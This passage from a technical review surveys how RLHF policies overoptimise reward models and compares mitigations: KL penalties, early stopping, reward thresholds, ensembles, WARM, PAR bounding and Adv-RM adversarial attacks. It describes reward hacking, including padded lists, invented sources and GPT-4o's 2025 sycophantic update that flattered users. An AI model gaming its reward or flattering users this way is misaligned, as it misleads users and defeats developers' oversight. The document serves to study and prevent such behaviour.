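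Other methods add the correction automatically. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) has a language model read the policy's highly rewarded responses, describe any suspicious patterns and turn them into penalties for later training. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits the reward into several dimensions and monitors how much each varies. When the pattern of variation drifts too far, it reweights the dimensions and tightens the KL limit. Both methods try to reduce overoptimisation by making the reward less stationary.

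An automated corrector can also fail together with the policy. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns that a policy and its evaluator may settle into reward hacking that is harder to see. It cites evidence that models trained on rewards they generate themselves still need outside human preferences to prevent this. Updating helps because it brings in new information about the true reward, which a second model with the same blind spots may not provide.

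### A changed reward mix in ChatGPT

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI described the incident in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (April 2025) and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025).

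According to the second post, the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought user ratings had probably amplified the problem, because they can favour agreeable answers. It presented this as an early assessment and published no experiment that removed the changes one at a time.

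A made-up example shows how adding a useful signal can have this effect. Suppose the main reward gives a frank answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.2 and 0.9. If the main reward has 80% of the weight, the frank answer scores higher, 0.84 to 0.66. At 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68, even though neither signal has changed.

The update probably optimised a proxy that had become worse in one respect. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* reports that sycophancy persisted without growing when reward models merely failed to detect it, and conjectures that it would grow if a reward model rewarded agreement. OpenAI's account fits this conjecture. The posts do not show that the policy had trouble adapting to a changed reward. If the ratings did contribute, as OpenAI believes, the policy adapted to the new mix of reward signals by becoming more sycophantic.

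OpenAI's usual checks did not stop the release. Its offline evaluations looked good, and the users who tried the model in a limited test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the positive results. User tests are a particularly weak check on a reward built from user ratings, because both can favour the same agreeable answers.

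### Training without new judgements

Not every developer retrains the reward model. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model after its initial pretraining, uses an existing public reward model, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2, and deliberately avoids new human labels. Its developers chose reinforcement learning over DPO so that the reward model would score the policy's latest responses, but no one judges those responses to correct the reward model.

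One published recipe cannot show how common this practice is or what large laboratories do privately. A public reward model is attractive because it requires no new labelling and gives every training run a fixed target. But it was trained on other models' outputs, and its errors remain uncorrected however much the new policy changes. The developers tracked average response length alongside the reward, which can reveal a familiar kind of exploitation, where the policy earns more reward by writing longer responses. Without new judgements, a recipe like this depends on limiting how strongly the policy is optimised and noticing when to stop.

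## What limits overoptimisation between updates?

Developers who retrain their reward model regularly still need to limit optimisation, because the policy trains on a frozen reward model between updates. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao and colleagues estimate how much the length of these intervals matters. They extend their fitted curve for reinforcement learning to $k$ equal rounds, each with a newly trained reward model. If the policy moves a total distance $d$, its predicted gold score is

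$$d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d + \beta \ln k).$$

With the invented values used earlier, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, a policy that moves a distance of 9 on one reward model finishes at 1.09, well below its peak of 1.79. Splitting that distance into four rounds of 2.25, each with a new reward model, would take it to 6.08. This assumes each new reward model guides the policy as well as the first one did, which Gao and colleagues did not test. The true benefit is probably smaller, because gains levelled off after about three rounds in Wolf and colleagues' experiments. Short intervals also require frequent judgements, and where these are too expensive, developers have to restrain the policy or make each reward model harder to exploit.

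### The KL penalty

A KL penalty discourages every departure from the reference model, whether it improves the answers or exploits an error. Suppose 98.9% of the reference model's answers are ordinary, 1% are excellent and 0.1% exploit a flaw in the reward model. Their true rewards are 0, 1 and −1, but the reward model gives the exploits a score of 2. At $\beta = 0.3$, the policy that maximises the penalised reward gives excellent answers 13.6% of the time and exploits 38.2% of the time, for an average true reward of −0.25. The average true reward is highest when $\beta$ is about 0.65. Exploits then fall to 2.1%, but excellent answers also fall to 4.4%, and the average true reward is 0.024, compared with 0.009 for the reference model.

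Gao and colleagues varied the penalty coefficient, using a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. Whatever the coefficient, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. A heavier penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, because the policy settled sooner, at a point it would otherwise have passed through. At a given divergence, the penalised policies had higher proxy scores but no measurably higher gold scores, so the penalty widened the gap between the two. They left the penalty out of their other experiments, but warn that the penalty's effect may be especially sensitive to the training settings.

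Lambert instead states that a higher penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given KL distance. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), by Fu, Zhao and colleagues, raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward and improved the policy's win rate. This does not establish Lambert's claim, because the experiment compared policies after equal amounts of training, not at equal KL distance. The heavier penalty may simply have kept the policy closer to its peak.

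Heavy-tailed errors can make the penalty completely ineffective, and Kwa and colleagues argue that this can happen even when developers adjust $\beta$ during training to hold the divergence at a target. In the earlier example, the reward exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^2$. Giving responses with rewards above 10,000 in 0.1% of cases adds about 0.012 nats of divergence. Raising that level to 1,000,000 multiplies the gain by 100 but raises the divergence only to 0.021 nats. A policy with a fixed divergence limit can therefore keep increasing its score by making rare exploits more extreme, and it may give up some quality elsewhere to stay within the limit. The open reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested did not appear to have such heavy tails.

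### Stopping early

If the penalty works like early stopping, developers could drop it and stop training at the peak, but they could not use the proxy score to find the peak because it usually keeps rising afterwards.

Asking people to compare checkpoints is reliable but needs many judgements. With 200 comparisons per checkpoint and a true win rate near 60%, the difference between two checkpoints has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Reducing that to 1 point takes about 4,800 comparisons per checkpoint. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* that human evaluation is costly and can easily miss small declines.

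An automatic judge is cheaper, but it can share the reward model's errors. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) evaluated policies with two judges. One was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data as the reward models used to train the policies. The other was PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on that data. PaLM 2 detected more reward hacking. A developer relying on the first judge would have stopped training too late or seen no reason to stop.

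Other methods look for warning signs in the reward model or the training curve. *InfoRM* (2024) trains the reward model to discard information irrelevant to preferences, then computes an indicator of overoptimisation from the resulting internal representation. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes an algorithm that tries to identify a "hacking threshold", the point at which true performance starts to fall.

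Developers cannot safely reuse the stopping point from another run. When Fu and colleagues trained Gemma 2 models on one dialogue dataset with unmodified rewards, the 2-billion-parameter model began reward hacking after about 10,000 steps and the 9-billion-parameter model after about 1,500. A step limit that suited the smaller model would have stopped the larger one far too late. They had adjusted the learning rate for each model, so these results are weak evidence about the effect of size.

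### Pursuing a reward only up to a threshold

Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) build the stopping point into the objective. The policy tries to stay as close as possible to the reference model while reaching a chosen average reward $\theta$. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a version with one learned reward model. The usual way to solve such a problem is to introduce a multiplier $\mu$ and optimise

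$$\min_{\mu}\max_{\pi}\; -\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \mu\,\big(\mathbb{E}[r] - \theta\big).$$

While the average reward is below $\theta$, the algorithm raises $\mu$, which gives reward more weight relative to staying close to the reference model. Once the average exceeds $\theta$, the algorithm lowers $\mu$ and the policy moves back toward the reference model. Unlike early stopping alone, this lets training continue without the policy drifting ever further away.

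With a single reward model, the best policy is the one that a KL penalty with $\beta = 1/\mu$ would produce. In the earlier example of two responses scoring 1 and 0, a target average of 0.73 gives the same policy as a KL coefficient of 1. The method therefore gives a better stopping point but does not improve the trade-off between proxy and true reward.

The method is more useful when there are several rewards, as in the original work by Moskovitz and colleagues, where the rewards were rule-based. Suppose one reward measures relevance and another measures length, and longer answers help only up to 200 words. A fixed weighted sum would keep rewarding extra words beyond that point. With a separate threshold for each reward, the policy can stop lengthening its answers while it continues to improve their relevance.

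The thresholds are hard to find. The 2025 version trained a policy with no KL penalty and compared its scores with a gold model's to see where the gold score peaked. Developers without a gold model would need enough human judgements to find that peak, as they already did for early stopping.

### Several reward models instead of one

Restraining the policy does nothing to correct the scores. An ensemble tries to make them more trustworthy by training several reward models and penalising responses on which they disagree. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues compare three ways of combining the scores $R_1, \dots, R_k$:

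$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{worst}} = \min_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{unc}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i \big(R_i - R_{\text{mean}}\big)^2.$$

The last formula subtracts a multiple of the variance, so the policy earns less for responses that divide the ensemble.

Here is a made-up example with three reward models and $\lambda = 0.5$.

| Response | True reward | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Lowest | Uncertainty-weighted |
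|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answer | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Answer with an invented source | −1.0 | 5.0 | −0.8 | −0.6 | 1.20 | −0.80 | −2.41 |
| Padded list | −0.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.70 | 1.60 | 1.70 |

With only the first two responses available, the one with the invented source gets the higher mean score because of one model's large error. The other two rules correctly rank the sound answer higher. But all three models overrate the padded list by about the same amount, so it scores highest under every rule, and the close agreement between the models makes its score look reliable.

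Coste and colleagues used a policy with 1.4 billion parameters, a gold model with 7 billion, and ensembles of five reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds. In some experiments they gave 25% of the comparisons the wrong label, roughly the rate at which human judges disagree. With best-of-$n$ sampling and reward models of 44 million parameters, ensembles raised the final gold score over single models by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. There was no overoptimisation up to 12,500 samples per prompt with the worst-case or uncertainty-weighted rule, but there was some with the mean when labels were noisy.

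Overoptimisation was harder to control with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the two cautious rules reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably reducing performance. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimisation required a coefficient of 0.2, which significantly lowered the final gold score. The ensemble let the policy move further from the reference model before the ensemble's errors became harmful.

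This may be because uncertainty weighting limits disagreement among the models. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5 times during PPO training when the policy optimised the mean, but only about 20% when it optimised the uncertainty-weighted score. Four or five models were enough to get the benefits, which persisted with reward models of 1.3 billion parameters.

### Errors that every reward model shares

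Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles on human preference data and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. For each task, they then trained five reward models from each language model, giving 25 per size. Reward models of the same size were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. At the largest size, accuracy on Reddit summarisation averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

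The reward models disagreed much more once a policy had optimised one of them, especially if they came from different pretraining runs. Two reward models from different runs chose a different best response out of 16 more than half the time. Reward models from the same run tended to overrate the same responses. Most ensembles, including those of Coste and colleagues, start from one pretrained model because pretraining several is expensive, so agreement among their members is weaker evidence of a response's quality than it appears.

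Summaries chosen by best-of-$n$ sampling with an ensemble of five large reward models from different pretraining runs beat the starting policy's summaries 90% of the time. The win rate was 87.3% with ensembles from the same pretraining run and 85.3% on average with single models. Under PPO, ensembles from different runs were also the least prone to reward hacking but did not prevent it.

Eisenstein and colleagues identified five ways in which policies exploited errors shared by the whole ensemble. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the helpfulness data, but roughly half of the policy's responses after it was trained on the ensemble. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. When the reward measured factual consistency instead, summaries became shorter and omitted numbers, leaving fewer claims that could be wrong.

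Reward models can agree on such errors because their disagreement is a good measure of uncertainty mainly near the boundary between preferred and rejected responses. Further from that boundary, all the networks may extrapolate in the same direction. This problem would also be easy to miss in Coste and colleagues' simulation, because a gold model with the same bias towards lists would not give them lower scores.

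The cautious rules have another weakness. Because comparisons leave the overall level of the scores open, each reward model can settle on a different one. If Model 3 subtracted 5 from every score on a prompt, its predictions would not change, but it would now always supply the lowest score. The ensemble would have become a single reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this by adding

$$\eta\,\big(r(x,y^+) + r(x,y^-)\big)^2$$

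to the training loss, where $y^+$ and $y^-$ are the preferred and rejected responses and $\eta$ is a small constant. This pushes the two scores towards a sum of zero and gives the models a common level. Even so, taking the lowest score did worse overall than the other rules in their experiments, while the mean was usually at or near the top.

### Cheaper combinations

Running five reward models on every response takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) instead attaches three output layers to one shared network with 1.3 billion parameters. Policies trained with this network reached gold scores similar to those from three full reward models. The shared network needed one pass over the training data, while each full model had three. But the three outputs depend on the same internal features, so they are likely to share errors. *UMM-RM* (2025)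 cites a comparison in which ensembles with small separate adapters inside the network were less prone to reward hacking than ensembles with only separate output layers.

Ramé and colleagues (2024) went further with weight averaged reward models (WARM). They train several reward models, then average their parameters into one network:

$$\phi_{\text{WARM}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\phi_m.$$

Scoring a response with the averaged model takes no more computation than with a single reward model. If reward models were linear in their parameters, averaging their weights would be the same as averaging their scores, so the padded list would still score 1.7 and the invented source 1.2. Real networks are not linear, so the results can differ, but WARM doesn't measure disagreement between the reward models and so can't penalise a response for it. Eisenstein and colleagues also point out that researchers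 had applied WARM only to reward models from a single pretraining run.

### Bounding the reward

Fu and colleagues leave the reward model alone and change how its scores enter policy training. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), compares each response with $M$ responses from the reference model:

$$r_{\text{PAR}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r - r_{\text{ref}}^{m})}}.$$

This is the average probability, according to the reward model, that a person would prefer the new response to the reference. A response that scores the same as the reference gets 0.5. One that scores 2 points higher gets 0.881, one 5 points higher gets 0.993, and none can exceed 1. Early improvements therefore raise the reward a lot, while further increases in score add little once the policy has improved.

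The bound removes the incentive for extreme exploits. In the heavy-tailed example, responses with rewards above 10,000 added at least 10 to the average reward when the policy gave them in 0.1% of cases. Under PAR, they could add at most 0.001. Kwa and colleagues also recommend bounded rewards, but warn that the bound has to apply to each response. If a developer bounds only the average, a policy can reach the ceiling through a few extreme responses and keep the KL penalty low by leaving the rest of its behaviour unchanged.

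PAR does not correct the reward model's rankings. With one reference response, a bad answer scored 3 points above the reference still earns more than a good answer scored 2 points above it, but the gap is much smaller (0.953 against 0.881). At a KL coefficient of 0.1, the original scores would multiply the odds of the bad answer over the good one by about 22,000, while PAR multiplies them by about 2.

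In their main comparison, Fu and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model for one pass over about 33,000 examples. DeepSeek-V3 judged the results. The table shows how often each policy beat the starting model, corrected for length, and its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation.

| Reward used in PPO | Win rate (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0 | 4.56 |
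| Original scores | 0.1 | 1.93 |
| Scores clipped to one standard deviation from the mean | 0.0 | 1.26 |
| Log-sigmoid of the score above a reference level | 47.6 | 4.82 |
| WARM with five reward models | 60.7 | 4.73 |
| Scores rescaled between the lowest and highest so far | 67.0 | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8 | 5.06 |

The failure of clipping shows that a bound alone is not enough. A probable reason is that the mean rises with the policy's scores, which raises the ceiling too, so the policy can keep gaining reward by scoring higher.

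These results overstate how much better PAR's best policy is than those of other methods, because they compare every method at the end of the run, after some policies had collapsed. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR has only a limited effect on the win rate of the best checkpoint. Its main advantage is that performance stays good for longer, so the developer has more time in which to stop training. In their experiments, the policy was still doing well when its training reward levelled off, so the levelling off is a practical signal to stop.

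A later revision of the paper also tests newer models. PAR prevented collapses in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. With the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, training on the original scores caused no obvious collapse, and PAR made little difference. PAR also helped less with GRPO, which has no critic.

That pattern suggests that PAR works partly by stabilising the critic. In the larger Gemma run with the original scores, the proxy reward eventually collapsed along with the win rate. Overoptimisation would have kept the proxy reward high, so at least the end of that decline looks like a failure of training. Fu and colleagues also prove that the variance of a return is at most $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ when each reward is below 1 in magnitude. At their discount factor of 0.999, this limit is a million, which is too loose to explain the improvement. A simpler and more informative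 bound is 0.25, because the score arrives only once, at the end of the response, and 0.25 is the largest variance a number between 0 and 1 can have.

Developers sometimes add new terms to the reward, such as a penalty for length. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* warns that each added term gives the policy something else to exploit. PAR avoids this risk because it only transforms the existing score.

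### Finding errors before the policy does

Bukharin and colleagues train a separate policy, the attacker, to find responses that a reward model overrates. They call the method Adv-RM. It needs the target reward model $R_1$ and a second one, $R_2$. For each prompt the attacker earns

$$R_{\text{adv}} = \begin{cases} R_1 - \lambda R_2 & \text{if } R_1 > T(x),\\ R_1 - C & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

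where $T(x)$ is the average $R_1$ score of ordinary responses to the prompt, $\lambda$ is usually above 1, and $C$ is large enough to make the second case always worse. The attacker therefore looks for responses that the target likes and the second model strongly dislikes.

The developers kept the responses with unusually large disagreement and paired each with an ordinary response that scored above average. They labelled the ordinary response as better, without asking a person, and added about 1,000 such pairs to the training data. They then trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

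In a simulated test with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and 8-billion-parameter reward models, the attacker succeeded on all 128 test prompts. Its responses scored above average on the target reward model but more than 1.96 standard deviations below average on the gold model. A policy trained for three times the optimal length produced such responses on only 1.3% of prompts. The attack also succeeded more than 80% of the time against large public reward models, including one with 340 billion parameters. Some of these models rewarded text with no punctuation or with random words in the middle.

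Ordinary overtraining has a low success rate, so it is unclear whether the attacker finds the errors that matter most in normal use. Bukharin and colleagues report that using the attacker does help, since policies could train on the improved reward models for three times as many steps before reward hacking appeared.

Their experiments also show a weakness in penalising disagreement directly. The disagreement between two reward models had a correlation of −0.70 with the gold score on the attacker's responses, but only −0.05 on ordinary responses. Disagreement is useful for finding extreme failures, but penalising it may only add noise to comparisons of ordinary responses.

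Adv-RM can still miss errors that both models share. In the three-response example, with $\lambda = 1.5$ and Models 1 and 2, the attacker would earn 6.2 for the invented source but −0.6 for the padded list, so it would not choose the list, even though both models wrongly score the list above the sound answer. So when the attack stops working, the reward model may still have faults that only human judges could reveal.

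### Do these methods also soften an update?

A method that reduces harm from one reward model may not make the next one easier to learn from. For example, refitting a reward model can shift the level and spread of its scores, so a threshold of 2.0 may require too much optimisation under the new model or none at all. The developer therefore has to find the threshold again after each update.

Averaging reward models should reduce random changes in score between refits. Suppose each refit draws every model's score for a response independently from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.6. The change in a single model's score from one refit to the next then has a standard deviation of 0.85, compared with 0.38 for the mean of five models and 0.57 for the lowest of the five. WARM should behave roughly like the mean. But if new comparisons move all five models' scores in the same direction,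 none of these combinations reduces that change.

PAR cancels any uniform shift in scores, because the same reward model scores both the response and the reference. It also limits the effect of changes in scale. If a refit doubles every score, the reward for a response that was 2 points above the reference rises from 0.881 to 0.982. But this damping can also weaken a useful correction. If the old reward model put an exploit 8 points above the reference and the new one puts it 5 points above, the policy's reward for the exploit falls only from 0.9997 to 0.993, which does little to discourage it. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, a KL penalty did not slow the policy's first response to an update.

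These predictions about updates come from the formulas, and the experiments on the methods do not test them. Gao, Coste, Eisenstein, Fu, Bukharin and their colleagues trained their policies on frozen reward models. Adv-RM retrains the reward model, but only before policy training begins. Wolf and colleagues combined reward models from successive rounds, but they measured the quality of the resulting policies, not how much each change disrupted learning. Coste and colleagues leave open whether ensembles would bring similar gains if developers kept retraining them on new judgements.
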